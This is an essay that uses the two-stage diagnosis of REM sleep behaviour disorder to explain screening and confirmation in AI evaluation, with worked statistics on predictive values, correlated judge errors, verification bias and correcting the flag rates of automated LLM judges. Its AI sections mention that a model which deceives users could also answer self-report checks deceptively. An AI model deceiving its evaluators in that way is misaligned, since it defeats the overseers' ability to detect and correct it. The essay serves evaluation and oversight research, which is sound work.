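# Screening and confirmation in AI evaluation: what the two-stage diagnosis of sleep disorders suggests

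## How sleep medicine separates probable from definite cases, and what the AI counterparts are

People with rapid eye movement (REM) sleep behaviour disorder, or RBD, talk, kick or punch as they act out their dreams. During REM sleep, the brainstem normally paralyses almost all the muscles needed for such movements, but in RBD this paralysis fails. Doctors first use a questionnaire, which takes a few minutes, to identify people who may have RBD. They then record those people's sleep overnight to confirm which of them do. People who test AI systems face a similar choice between quick checks they can run on every model and slow investigations they have time for on only a few. Sleep researchers have already measured how often each kind of test is wrong.

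*Rapid eye movement behaviour disorder* (Weeks, D'Costa and colleagues, 2014) describes a man of 70 whose wife prompted him to seek help. For seven or eight years he had dreamed almost nightly of being chased or attacked, and had shouted, kicked and punched in his sleep. He had tried to choke his wife, who now slept in another room, and he used two belts to strap himself to the bed frame. Weeks and colleagues mention no questionnaire for REM sleep behaviour disorder (RBD), but he would have answered yes to the shortest one in use, which asks little more than whether a person seems to act out dreams. He then spent a night in the laboratory, recorded by a camera and sensors on his body. His muscle tone rose during parts of REM sleep, when it should have been almost absent, and he thrashed his arms. The recording showed no seizure activity and hardly any interrupted breathing, which counted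 against epilepsy and sleep apnoea, two other causes of violent behaviour during sleep. The doctors diagnosed RBD, and a low dose of the sedative clonazepam largely stopped the episodes.

He thrashed that night but did nothing more violent. This is usual, since violent episodes are rare even in severe RBD and most of the movements are tiny, according to Högl and Stefani (2016), in *REM sleep behavior disorder (RBD)*. But the loss of paralysis underlying the behaviour hardly varies from one night to the next, so a single laboratory recording is normally enough to detect it, even if the patient does nothing violent that night.

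### Why the label matters

According to Weeks and colleagues, 33 to 65 per cent of RBD patients report a sleep-related injury to themselves or a bed partner. The larger concern is that RBD often precedes neurological disease. When it appears without such a disease or other clear cause, doctors call it isolated RBD, and it is often an early stage of Parkinson's disease, dementia with Lewy bodies or, less often, multiple system atrophy. Bergmann, Högl and Stefani (2024), in *Clinical neurophysiology of REM parasomnias*, cite a meta-analysis in which 33.5 per cent of patients had developed one of these diseases after five years and 82.4 per cent after ten and a half. *Sleep Disturbance, Sleep Disorders and Co-Morbidities* cites a cohort of 1,280 patients with a somewhat lower figure, 73.5 per cent over twelve years.

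Guerra-Crespo, Ortega-Robles and Arias-Carrión (2026), in *Rapid eye movement sleep behavior disorder as a model of early neurodegeneration*, rank isolated RBD among the most specific early clinical signs of these diseases. They reserve the term for cases confirmed by video recording, and note that no trial has yet shown that early treatment changes the course of the disease.

So a diagnosis of isolated REM sleep behavior disorder is serious news, and patients can do little in response beyond making the bedroom safe, treating the symptoms and joining research. *The Tasmania-London protocol to detect isolated rapid eye movement sleep behavior disorder* (Bramich, Noyce and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for cases among older Tasmanians. The ethics committee required the researchers to tell participants their results, and people who preferred not to know could decline to continue. A false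 positive could lead someone who actually has treatable sleep apnoea to expect Parkinson's disease.

### What a definite diagnosis requires

The usual criteria come from the International Classification of Sleep Disorders, the handbook of the American Academy of Sleep Medicine. Högl and Stefani list four:

- The patient repeatedly talks, shouts or makes complex movements while asleep.
- These episodes happen in REM sleep, either because a recording shows it or because a history of acted-out dreams makes it a fair presumption.
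- Polysomnography, an overnight recording of brain waves, eye movements, muscle activity and breathing, shows REM sleep without atonia, the technical name for the missing paralysis.
- No other sleep disorder, mental disorder, medication or substance explains the trouble better.

The third criterion needs a threshold because healthy sleepers also twitch a little. The handbook uses the figure from the Sleep Innsbruck Barcelona group, which divided REM sleep into 30-second stretches, counted those with muscle activity in the chin or forearms, and set the threshold at 27 per cent of stretches.

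The International RBD Study Group, a research network, has stricter criteria than the handbook. Its guideline, *Video-polysomnography procedures for diagnosis of rapid eye movement sleep behavior disorder (RBD)* (Cesari, Heidbreder and colleagues, 2022), requires muscle activity above a published cut-off and at least one episode, caught on video or audio, that an observer can read as dream enactment. Suppose a wife reports that her husband has punched in his sleep for years, and the muscle sensors show that he lacks the normal paralysis of REM sleep, but he lies still and silent throughout the recorded night. He meets the handbook's criteria for RBD but not the Study Group's.

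Other rules allow a diagnosis without full confirmation from a sleep recording. Under the handbook, doctors can make a provisional diagnosis on clinical judgment when the recording shows complex behaviour but too little muscle activity, according to GPnotebook, a reference site for clinicians. DSM-5, the American psychiatric manual, does not require a recording for a patient who has the symptoms and already has Parkinson's disease or a related diagnosis, according to *Probable REM Sleep Behavior Disorder Is a Risk Factor for Symptom Progression*.

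A "definite" case is one that has met an agreed rule, but parts of that rule are not firmly established. The Study Group calls for at least fifteen minutes of REM sleep without an episode to exclude RBD, a threshold based on expert opinion. Snoring can leave traces in the chin sensor's recording that a careless scorer mistakes for muscle activity. Some people's muscles also stay active in REM sleep even though they have never acted out a dream. According to the guideline, these people are prodromal, meaning on the way to the disorder, but the boundary between prodromal and definite RBD is still unclear.

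### What the questionnaires ask, and why they stop at "probable"

The shortest screen, the RBD Single-Question Screen, is a single question about whether anyone has ever told you, or you have ever suspected, "that you seem to 'act out your dreams' while asleep". The examples given are punching, flailing and running movements. Answering yes counts as a positive screen.

The most widely used longer form is the RBD Screening Questionnaire. It has ten items with thirteen yes-or-no answers and takes about five minutes, according to *Accuracy of Rating Scales and Clinical Measures for Screening* (Skorvanek, Feketeova and colleagues, 2018). *Isolated REM sleep behaviour disorder* (Bramich, King and colleagues, 2022) quotes the statement "I know that my arms or legs move when I sleep" and another about often having aggressive or action-filled dreams. Each yes earns a point, and researchers commonly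 treat five points as positive.

A person can score five points without having RBD. The form gives one point each for making sounds during sleep, sudden limb movements and generally disturbed sleep, and two more for items about waking in the night. Someone with severe sleep apnoea could answer yes to all of these. Periodic limb movements, sleepwalking and nightmares can also look like RBD.

The telephone interviews in the Tasmanian study show how alike the stories can sound at first. Everyone interviewed had already answered yes to the single question online. One woman's husband slept with his hands in front of his face to avoid her punches, and the researchers rated her high risk. Another woman recalled a lot of kicking and punching during nightmares, but they rated her low risk. A sleep study had since found that she had severe apnoea, and the kicking had stopped once she began sleeping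 with a breathing machine.

Screening can also miss real cases, because many patients do not know what they do at night, and those who sleep alone have nobody to tell them. The Mayo Sleep Questionnaire partly addresses this by having the bed partner answer the questions.

Better wording would improve the questionnaires only to a limited extent, because one of the diagnostic criteria concerns muscle tone during REM sleep, which neither the sleeper nor the partner can observe. Högl and Stefani therefore hold that a questionnaire can support only a diagnosis of probable REM sleep behavior disorder (RBD). The questionnaires flag many clinic patients who turn out to have something else, and population surveys find several times more suspected cases than sleep recordings confirm.

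Doctors keep using screening questionnaires because polysomnograms are hard to get. Bramich, King and colleagues report that a polysomnogram in the United States costs roughly 800 US dollars and involves a wait of three to nine months. When they wrote, only one service in Tasmania, which had a population of 530,000, could make the full recording. In *A gradual and sustainable approach to diagnosing sleep and circadian disturbances* (2026), Guarnieri, Hoxhaj and colleagues still recommend that clinicians who treat dementia begin with questionnaires and keep the video recording for selected patients.

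The terms are less standardized than the procedure. A score of five or more on the same ten-item form makes a patient a "possible" case in *Abnormal Gray Matter Volume and Functional Connectivity in Parkinson's Disease* and a "probable" one in *Smaller pineal gland is associated with rapid eye movement sleep behavior disorder*. In their review of screening tools in *Isolated REM Sleep Behaviour Disorder*, Cesari, Brink‐Kjaer and colleagues (2025) also prefer "possible". *Prevalence and Clinical Characteristics of Probable REM Behavior Disorder* uses "probable" for a diagnosis that a clinician makes by interview, which is stronger evidence than a questionnaire answer. *Assessing prevalence and risk factors for REM sleep behavior disorder* drops the qualifier and counts a yes to the single question as RBD. Readers therefore need to check what evidence each label is based on. The most important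 distinction is between a positive screen that nobody has confirmed, which is the most common meaning of "probable", and a positive recording.

### The measures of accuracy

Researchers judge how good a screen is by comparing it with a reference standard, the test whose result they agree to treat as the truth. For RBD, that is video-polysomnography. In an example with numbers invented to keep the arithmetic easy, a clinic gives 200 people both the questionnaire and a night in the laboratory.

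| | Recording shows RBD | Recording shows no RBD | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire positive | 16 | 36 | 52 |
| Questionnaire negative | 4 | 144 | 148 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

*Prevalence*, or the base rate, is the share of the group that has the condition, here 20 of 200, or 10 per cent. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the screen flags, here 16 of 20, or 80 per cent. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, here 144 of 180, or 80 per cent.

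All three come from the columns of the table, but a person who has just received a positive result needs figures from the rows. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here only 16 of 52, or 31 per cent. The *negative predictive value* is the share of unflagged people who don't have it, here 144 of 148, or 97 per cent. The screen classifies four in five people correctly in each column, but more than two thirds of its positives are false because the clinic has nine times as many people without RBD as with it.

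The *likelihood ratio*, the factor by which a result multiplies the odds that the condition is present, connects the two views. For a positive result, it equals sensitivity divided by the share of non-cases that the screen wrongly flags, which here is 80 per cent over 20 per cent, or 4. Before the test, the odds of RBD are 20 to 180, or 1 to 9. A positive answer raises them to 4 to 9, which matches the 16 and 36 in the top row. For a negative result, the ratio is 20 per cent over 80 per cent, or one quarter, so the odds fall to 1 to 36, which matches the 4 and 144 in the row below.

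### The AI counterparts

Like sleep clinics, evaluators of AI systems have tests ranging from cheap to expensive. The comparison suggests a way to organise evaluation, but does not imply that models are patients or that their bad behaviour is an illness.

The simplest test is to ask a language model whether it tends to deceive its users, much as a sleep clinic gives patients a questionnaire. Patients may not know the answers. A model's description of itself may also be wrong, because it is a product of training and nothing guarantees that it matches the model's behavior elsewhere. The AI case is harder because a model that deceives its users can also give deceptive answers to the questionnaire.

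An automated judge is a second language model that reads the target model's transcripts and labels each one, for example as deceptive or harmless. Its role is roughly that of the bed partner, who observes behavior from outside and can report only what happened while they were watching. An auditing agent is an AI agent that makes up its own questions and scenarios, sees how the target model responds, and follows up on anything odd. The Tasmanian telephone interview served a similar purpose. It consisted of fifteen questions, took 20 to 40 minutes, and was given only to people who had already screened positive.

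Self-reports, judges and auditing agents usually work as black-box tests, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box tests also read the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, or alter them to see what changes. White-box tests are the closest counterpart to the electrodes on the chin and forearm, but the comparison is loose. Sleep physicians know how much muscle tone is normal in REM sleep and have published cut-offs for too much of it, including the 27 per cent line. Evaluators have no agreed internal measurement for deception and no comparable cut-off.

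In the most intensive evaluations, human experts investigate a single model at length with whatever tools they have, much as a sleep physician reads the whole night's record before deciding. Such an investigation is often the best available reference standard for less intensive tests, but it can miss things. Researchers can be surer whether a model has an unwanted behaviour when they have trained that behaviour into it themselves.

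"Probable" and "definite" are not standard labels in AI evaluation, even though OpenAI and Google DeepMind both test their models at two levels. If the terms were borrowed from sleep medicine, a probable flag would be a positive result, not yet followed up, from a judge or another quick screen. A definite flag would be a positive result from the more intensive test, though it could still be wrong, as a positive laboratory sleep study can be.

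## The mathematics of testing in two stages

As in the clinic example, the chance that a flag is correct depends on prevalence as well as sensitivity and specificity. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, combines these three numbers. Applying it twice gives the accuracy of a screen followed by a confirmatory test.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Suppose a tester examines N subjects, and a share π of them have the condition. The test correctly flags N × π × sensitivity subjects and wrongly flags N × (1 − π) × (1 − specificity). Dividing the first number by the second gives the odds that a flagged subject is a true case:

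odds after a positive result = [π / (1 − π)] × [sensitivity / (1 − specificity)]

The first bracket is the odds before the test, and the second is the likelihood ratio of a positive result. Dividing the odds after a positive result by one plus those odds gives a probability, the positive predictive value. Odds of 4 to 1, for instance, become 4/5, or 80 per cent.

A blood test for prostate cancer shows how much the starting odds matter. Habibzadeh (2025), in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, takes the test's sensitivity as 72 per cent and its specificity as 93 per cent, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 10 for a positive result. Habibzadeh assumes that 80 per cent of 80-year-old men have the cancer, so a positive result at that age is correct about 97 per cent of the time. For 25-year-old men, the assumed prevalence is 0.5 per cent, and a positive result is correct less than 5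 per cent of the time.

When a second test follows, the odds after the first test become the starting odds for the second, so the likelihood ratios multiply:

odds after two positive results = odds before × ratio of test 1 × ratio of test 2

This holds only if, among subjects with the same true status, the second test errs equally often whether or not the screen flagged them. Statisticians call this conditional independence, and real pairs of tests often lack it.

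### Ten thousand subjects

Suppose, for illustration, that the screen has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.60, and the confirmatory test has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.99. The tester screens 10,000 subjects and gives the confirmatory test only to those who screen positive. The table shows the expected counts at two levels of prevalence.

| | Cases, 1% prevalence | Non-cases | Correct flags | Cases, 10% prevalence | Non-cases | Correct flags |
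|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 100 | 9,900 | | 1,000 | 9,000 | |
| Positive on the screen | 90 | 3,960 | 2.2% | 900 | 3,600 | 20% |
| Positive on both tests | 85.5 | 39.6 | 68% | 855 | 36 | 96% |

At 1 per cent prevalence, the screen flags 4,050 of 10,000 subjects, of whom 90 are true cases. The odds that a subject is a true case start at 1 to 99. The screen's likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.40, or 2.25, which raises the odds to 1 to 44. The confirmatory test's ratio is 0.95/0.01, or 95, which raises them to about 2.2 to 1. Most of the evidence in a definite flag comes from the second test.

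The screen is still worth having. If the tester skipped it and gave all 10,000 subjects the confirmatory test, that test would flag 95 true cases and 99 non-cases, so only 49 per cent of its flags would be correct. Screening first cuts the number of expensive tests by more than half and raises the share of correct flags to 68 per cent.

The drawback is lower sensitivity. The screen misses ten cases and the second test misses 4.5 of the remaining 90, so the sequence catches 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5 per cent. A better second test cannot catch the first ten, because those subjects never reach it. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) likewise notes that clinical pathways in general perform badly if the first test has poor sensitivity, however good the second test is.

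At 10 per cent prevalence, a probable flag is correct 20 per cent of the time and a definite flag 96 per cent. At 0.1 per cent prevalence, a definite flag from the same two tests would be correct only about 18 per cent of the time. Evaluators usually don't know how common a behaviour is among the models under test, so they should calculate a flag's predictive value for a range of plausible prevalences.

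Even that range is idealised, because it assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed as prevalence changes. Habibzadeh cites a review of 23 meta-analyses in which specificity tended to be lower where the disease was more common, while sensitivity hardly changed.

### When both tests make the same mistakes

Suppose that 5 per cent of the screen's false positives have a feature that always causes the second test to flag them too, and that the second test wrongly flags the rest at its usual rate of 1 per cent. At 1 per cent prevalence, the feature produces 198 false positives and the usual error rate produces about 38 more, alongside the same 85.5 true cases. The share of definite flags that are correct drops from 68 per cent to about 27 per cent.

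An evaluator could miss this by measuring the second test only on subjects without the troublesome feature. That trial would still give a specificity of 99 per cent, but with so many shared errors, the specificity across all 9,900 non-cases would be about 97 per cent. If it were 99 per cent across all the non-cases, the second test would produce only 99 false positives. In the worst case, the screen would also have flagged all 99 of those subjects, and 46 per cent of definite flags would be correct.

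The general formulas add a covariance, a measure of how far two tests' results go together, to the simple products. *Two serum ELISAs* is the short name of a French sheep-disease study that sets them out; in full it is *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*. For two tests in series:

- combined sensitivity = Se₁ × Se₂ + covariance among cases
- combined specificity = 1 − [(1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) + covariance among non-cases]

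Some agreement between the two tests among the cases helps, because the second test then rarely misses a case that the screen has caught. In the example, it could raise the combined sensitivity from 85.5 per cent to at most 90 per cent. Agreement among the non-cases is harmful, and its effect is much larger. The product of the two false-positive rates is only 0.004, so a covariance of 0.006 raises the combined false-positive rate to 0.01, which produces the 46 per cent case.

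Fanshawe and colleagues give real figures for a stool test that looks for hidden blood as a sign of bowel cancer. Among 1,299 patients without cancer, the first sample was positive in 129 and a second sample in 111. If the errors were independent, about 11 of these patients would have tested positive both times, but 63 did, presumably because someone who bleeds for a harmless reason often does so again. Repeating the same test is therefore close to the worst choice of second stage.

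Sleep medicine does better because a questionnaire and a recording of muscle tone use different evidence, but heavy snoring can still cause errors in both.

With AI systems, the obvious second stage is another language model, but language models share many errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models label the same 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The panel was equivalent to only about 2.2 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one kind of shared error, in which a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer itself. The effect was strongest when the judge and the model under test came from the same provider or family.

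A second model reading the same transcript adds less than its own error rates suggest, because it tends to fail on the same cases as the first. A test that uses different evidence, such as the target model's internal activations or a rerun of the scenario with the details changed, is more likely to fail on different cases. Evaluators can check whether it does only by running both tests on the same labelled examples and counting how often both get the same example wrong.

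### The cases nobody checks

An evaluator who runs the confirmatory test only on the screen's positives never learns how many cases the screen missed. At 1 per cent prevalence, the ten missed cases are among the 5,950 negatives. The screen flagged every case in the evaluator's records, so it seems to have missed none.

This is verification bias, the distortion that arises when a test's result affects who gets the reference standard. It is common in medicine because, as *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains, the reference standard is often too invasive or costly to give to people who screened negative.

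*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) describes an invented cancer-screening programme with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds 50 cancers. Of the 400 with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds 5 cancers. Among the biopsied patients alone, the scan's sensitivity is 50 out of 55, or 91 per cent.

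The standard remedy is the Begg-Greenes correction, which scales each group back up to its full size. If 50 of 75 biopsied patients with abnormal scans have cancer, then about 67 of all 100 patients with abnormal scans should have it. If 5 of 40 biopsied patients with normal scans have cancer, then about 50 of all 400 should. The correction lowers the scan's estimated sensitivity from 91 per cent (50 out of 55) to 57 per cent (67 out of 117) and raises its estimated specificity from 58 to 91 per cent.

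The method assumes that only the test result influenced who was verified. An evaluator who rereads only the unflagged transcripts that look odd breaks that assumption and will usually overstate how much the screen missed.

In the 10,000-subject example there is one missed case for every 595 negatives. Checking a random 595 of them, a tenth of the total, would add about 15 per cent to the 4,050 follow-up tests and find one missed case on average. The corrected sensitivity would then be 90 per cent, which is the right answer. But about 35 per cent of the time the check would find no missed cases, giving a corrected sensitivity of 100 per cent, and finding two would give 82 per cent. Cronin and Vickers found the same problem in published work. In one study of a test for cervical cancer, the corrected sensitivity was reported as 100 per cent, but a single missed case would have cut it to 70 per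 cent.

If the checkers use the confirmatory test itself, with its specificity of 0.99, it would wrongly flag about six of the 595 negatives for the one true case it might find, and someone would have to investigate those flags by a more reliable method. The test may also miss more cases here than its published sensitivity implies. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* notes that when two tests tend to agree, the second is more sensitive among subjects positive on the first and less sensitive among the negatives. For the same reason, Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues (2010) warn in *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* that accuracy figures for the second test in a series depend on the first and may not hold outside that series.

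Evaluators can get more from a fixed number of checks by sampling unevenly. If the screen produces a score, missed cases probably cluster just below the threshold, so it helps to check more negatives there and fewer elsewhere. Each checked negative is then weighted by the number of negatives it represents. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends this kind of weighting for estimating the error rates of a language model that labels online content.

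### Flagging a transcript and flagging a model

An automated judge labels individual transcripts, but evaluators often need to decide about a whole model. Suppose a model never shows the unwanted behaviour, and a judge with a specificity of 0.99 reads 1,000 of its transcripts. The judge will wrongly flag about ten of them. If one flagged transcript were enough to fail a model, practically every model without the behaviour would fail.

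Vets meet this problem when they test herds. *Towards Risk-Based Test Protocols*, a study of tuberculosis in British cattle, uses the mean of the published specificities to calculate that nine out of ten tests of an average-sized, disease-free herd would produce at least one false positive. With the government's higher figure of 0.999, about one in ten would. A healthy herd's chance of passing depends only on the test's specificity and the number of animals tested, according to *Serological Patterns of Brucellosis, Leptospirosis and Q Fever in Bos indicus Cattle*. For n independent tests, that chance is the specificity raised to the power n, so testing more animals makes a false alarm more likely.

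One solution is to raise the threshold to, say, 20 flagged transcripts in 1,000. A clean model would reach it in only about one in 300 evaluations. But a model that misbehaves in one transcript in 1,000 would add, on average, less than one flag to the ten false ones, which is too few to notice. Even with a judge whose sensitivity is 0.90, the behaviour would have to appear in about 1.1 per cent of transcripts before the expected count reached 20.

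For rare behaviour, following up each flagged transcript works better, and it takes little work because there are only about ten per model. If the follow-up also has a specificity of 0.99 and its errors are independent of the first stage's, the chance that a clean transcript is wrongly flagged at both stages is 1 in 10,000. With 1,000 transcripts per model, about one clean model in ten will still have a confirmed flag. An evaluator who tests dozens of models should expect a few of these, and more if the two stages share errors.

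Accuracy figures also need a unit. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied the automated quality gate on an agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch, the gate caught 2 of 9 recurring problems that human reviewers had found. In another, it flagged none of 100 conversations, although reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects. Zhang and colleagues don't combine these results into one detection rate, because problems, defects and conversations are different units. A sensitivity of 2 in 9 for recurring problems can't be used directly in a formula for the share of bad transcripts.

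### What zero flags can rule out

If a behaviour occurs in a share r of transcripts, the chance that n independent transcripts contain no example is (1 − r)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5 per cent when rn is about 3. So when n transcripts contain no example, the upper 95 per cent limit on r is about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives this "rule of three" for drug trials in which no patient suffered a particular side effect.

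If a judge flags none of 3,000 transcripts, the upper limit on the rate of bad transcripts is 0.1 per cent, provided the judge misses nothing. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.2 flags a fifth of the bad transcripts, so zero flags limits the rate of detectable examples to 0.1 per cent and the true rate to 0.5 per cent. In general, the limit after zero flags is 3/(n × sensitivity), where n is the number of transcripts.

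A judge that flags none of 3,000 transcripts must use a very strict threshold, because even with a specificity of 0.99 it would raise about 30 false flags if the model were clean. Strict thresholds tend to lower sensitivity. The ordering agent's gate was an extreme case because its software could fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. An absence of failures therefore put no upper limit on how common the quality problems that the reviewers found could be.

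Bayes' rule gives another way to weigh a clean result. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compares the hypothesis that a model produces harmful output at some worrying rate with the hypothesis that it does so at half that rate. Each clean trial is slightly more likely under the lower rate, and the likelihood ratio for n clean trials is the ratio of the two probabilities of a clean trial, raised to the power n.

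If the two possible failure rates are 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, a perfect score on 520 prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77, which is a small change. If the rates are 1 and 0.5 per cent, 138 clean prompts are enough to halve the odds and 458 to cut them tenfold. Clean results are therefore much weaker evidence against rare failures than against common ones.

The same calculation shows how much evidence is lost with a weak judge. If a perfect judge finds 3,000 transcripts clean, the likelihood ratio for a rate of 0.1 per cent against one of 0.05 per cent is about 0.22, which cuts the odds of the higher rate by a factor of four and a half. If the judge's sensitivity is 0.2, the ratio is about 0.74, the same as a perfect judge would give with 600 clean transcripts.

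All of this assumes independent trials. If 3,000 transcripts come from 30 scenarios, each run 100 times with small variations, they hold much less information than 3,000 separate scenarios would.

### Correcting an observed flag rate

Sometimes the evaluator wants to know only how common a behaviour is, and doesn't need to know which transcripts contain it. The raw flag rate is a poor guide, because it mixes true and false flags. If θ is the true rate, the share of transcripts that the judge flags is

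p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The screen in the worked example flags 40.5 per cent of subjects. The formula corrects this to (0.405 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.005/0.5, or 1 per cent, which is the true figure. The formula can also raise an estimate. Habibzadeh describes a survey of dogs in Egypt in which 3.8 per cent tested positive for a bacterial infection. The tests had a sensitivity of only 28.1 per cent but a specificity of 99.9 per cent, and the corrected rate was 13.2 per cent.

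The denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is called Youden's J. It equals 1 for a perfect test. When J is 0, the test flags cases and non-cases equally often, so the flag rate doesn't depend on θ and the formula divides by zero. When J is close to 0, dividing by it magnifies small errors in the numerator.

The screen's J of 0.5 is not especially low, but its estimate is already unreliable at this prevalence. If the evaluator had measured a specificity of 0.60 when it was really 0.61, the true rate would be 2.9 per cent, not 1 per cent. Assuming a specificity of 0.59 would give an estimate of minus 1 per cent. Even with both error rates known exactly, chance variation among 10,000 subjects gives a 95 per cent interval from below zero to 2.9 per cent.

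Adding the second stage makes the estimate much more precise. Together, the two tests have a sensitivity of 0.855, a specificity of 0.996 and a J of 0.851, and the interval narrows to roughly 0.7 to 1.3 per cent. However, the evaluator must know the combined sensitivity to calculate this estimate, which again requires checking some negatives.

Researchers who label text with language models have run into these limits. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labelled examples from which to estimate specificity on one dataset, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches police crash reports for harm to pregnant women, applies the correction only to the reports picked out by a first search, where the prevalence is 78 per cent. Across all reports, the prevalence is near one in a thousand, and false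 positives would far outnumber the true cases. Zhang and colleagues point out that the formula can't recover the true rate when a gate flags nothing.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt the estimator to automated judges. Their method estimates the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a smaller group of examples labelled by both people and the judge. The confidence interval allows for chance variation in both the calibration set and the test data. A judge can label a huge test set cheaply, so the human labels become the main source of uncertainty. In one of their illustrations, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, it takes about 200 human labels to get an interval narrower than ten percentage points.

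Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, argue for prediction-powered inference instead. It takes the judge's flag rate on the test set and subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled sample, so it never divides by J. A refined version gives the judge less weight when its labels are less informative. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, even the basic version is more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect. When they simulated a judge with sensitivity and specificity both at 0.6 (J = 0.2), the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of the best methods.

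The choice depends on how the evaluator picked the labelled examples. Prediction-powered inference requires them to resemble the test data, including in how common the behaviour is. Rogan-Gladen requires only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and Lee and colleagues show that it remains accurate when the base rate differs between the labelled examples and the test data. When the outcome is common, a random sample is easy to get and Chen and colleagues' advice is sound. If a behaviour occurs in 1 per cent of transcripts, a random sample of 200 would contain about two examples, too few to estimate how often the judge misses it. Evaluators would have to add known examples to the calibration set, and Rogan-Gladen is designed for that case.

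The correction can also fail if the judge's accuracy depends on what it is marking. A judge may detect staged deception more easily than real deception, or read one model's style better than another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that one judge had a J of 0.18 when marking one model's answers to biology questions and 0.53 when marking another's. Using one model's calibration to correct both models' scores can make the worse model appear better. In Fiedler's simulations, once the gap in J between two models reached 0.3, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the raw one. Evaluators comparing models therefore need human labels for each model, at least until the judge has proved equally accurate on all of them.

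## Clinic studies: questionnaires checked against overnight recordings

Sleep researchers have measured the sensitivity and specificity of RBD questionnaires in more than a dozen clinic studies. In most of them, everyone who filled in the form also had overnight video-polysomnography to check the result. The results vary widely. With the same form and threshold, one team flagged 2 per cent of people without RBD and another flagged 54 per cent. Much of the difference comes from which people each team included in its group without RBD.

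### The ten-item form and its control groups

Stiasny-Kolster, Mayer and colleagues introduced the ten-item form in *The REM sleep behavior disorder screening questionnaire* (2007). With a threshold of five points, it flagged 96 per cent of 54 patients whose RBD had been confirmed by a sleep recording.

The first of two control groups was 160 people in whom a history and a recording had ruled out RBD, though 153 of them had some other sleep problem. They scored 4.6 points on average, just under the threshold, and about 70 of them screened positive, so specificity was only 56 per cent. The second group was 133 healthy people who had no recording, but RBD is so rare in the general population that few of them, if any, can have had it. They scored 2.0 points on average, and specificity was 92 per cent.

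A positive result therefore multiplies the odds of RBD by 12 when the comparison group is healthy people, but by only 2.2 when it is other sleep clinic patients.

Most teams that translated the questionnaire found the same gap. The table adds figures from *Validation of the Turkish Version of the Rapid Eye Movement Sleep Behavior*, the Italian study *National validation and proposed revision of REM sleep behavior disorder screening questionnaire* (Marelli, Rancoita and colleagues, 2016), and a Korean study that Skorvanek and colleagues include in their review. All three studies use a threshold of five points.

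| Version | People with RBD | People without RBD | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54 | 133 healthy | 96% | 92% |
| Original | 54 | 160, nearly all with other sleep problems | 96% | 56% |
| Turkish | 17 | 78 healthy | 100% | 87% |
| Turkish | 17 | 28 with sleep apnoea | 100% | 64% |
| Korean | 47 | 58 healthy | 89% | 98% |
| Korean | 47 | 213 with sleep apnoea | 89% | 78% |
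| Italian | 76 | 405, three quarters with other sleep disorders | 97% | 46% |

A Chinese study in the same review is an exception, with higher specificity against patients with other sleep problems (82 per cent) than against 50 healthy people (76 per cent).

A questionnaire's specificity depends on who is tested, because it is an average over the kinds of people without the disorder, weighted by their shares. If half the people without RBD in a waiting room had sleep apnoea and half were healthy, the Turkish figures would give a specificity of about 76 per cent. Adding more healthy people would raise that figure with the same questionnaire. AI evaluators can likewise make an automated judge look better by testing it on blatant lies and on transcripts in which nothing suspicious happens. Honest mistakes that look like lies would make a harder control group.

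Predictive values from such studies apply even less well to other populations. The Turkish researchers report a positive predictive value of 63 per cent against both control groups, although specificity differed by 23 points. The predictive values match by coincidence, because the control groups differed in size. About ten of the 78 healthy people screened positive, and so did about ten of the 28 apnoea patients, so in each comparison 17 of roughly 27 positives were correct.

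### The conditions that mimic RBD

For a Czech version of the form, Bušková, Peřinová and colleagues (2019), in *Validation of the REM sleep behavior disorder screening questionnaire in the Czech*, recorded all 306 participants, including the healthy volunteers. The 81 RBD patients scored 9.4 points on average. The other groups show which conditions come closest:

- Other parasomnias, a class of unwanted behaviours in sleep that includes sleepwalking, averaged 6.8 points, well above the threshold.
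- Narcolepsy and other disorders of excessive sleepiness averaged 5.0.
- Insomnia averaged 4.3.
- Obstructive sleep apnoea, in which the airway repeatedly closes, averaged 4.0.
- Restless legs and periodic limb movements, which are repetitive leg movements during sleep, averaged 3.8.
- Healthy volunteers averaged 3.5.

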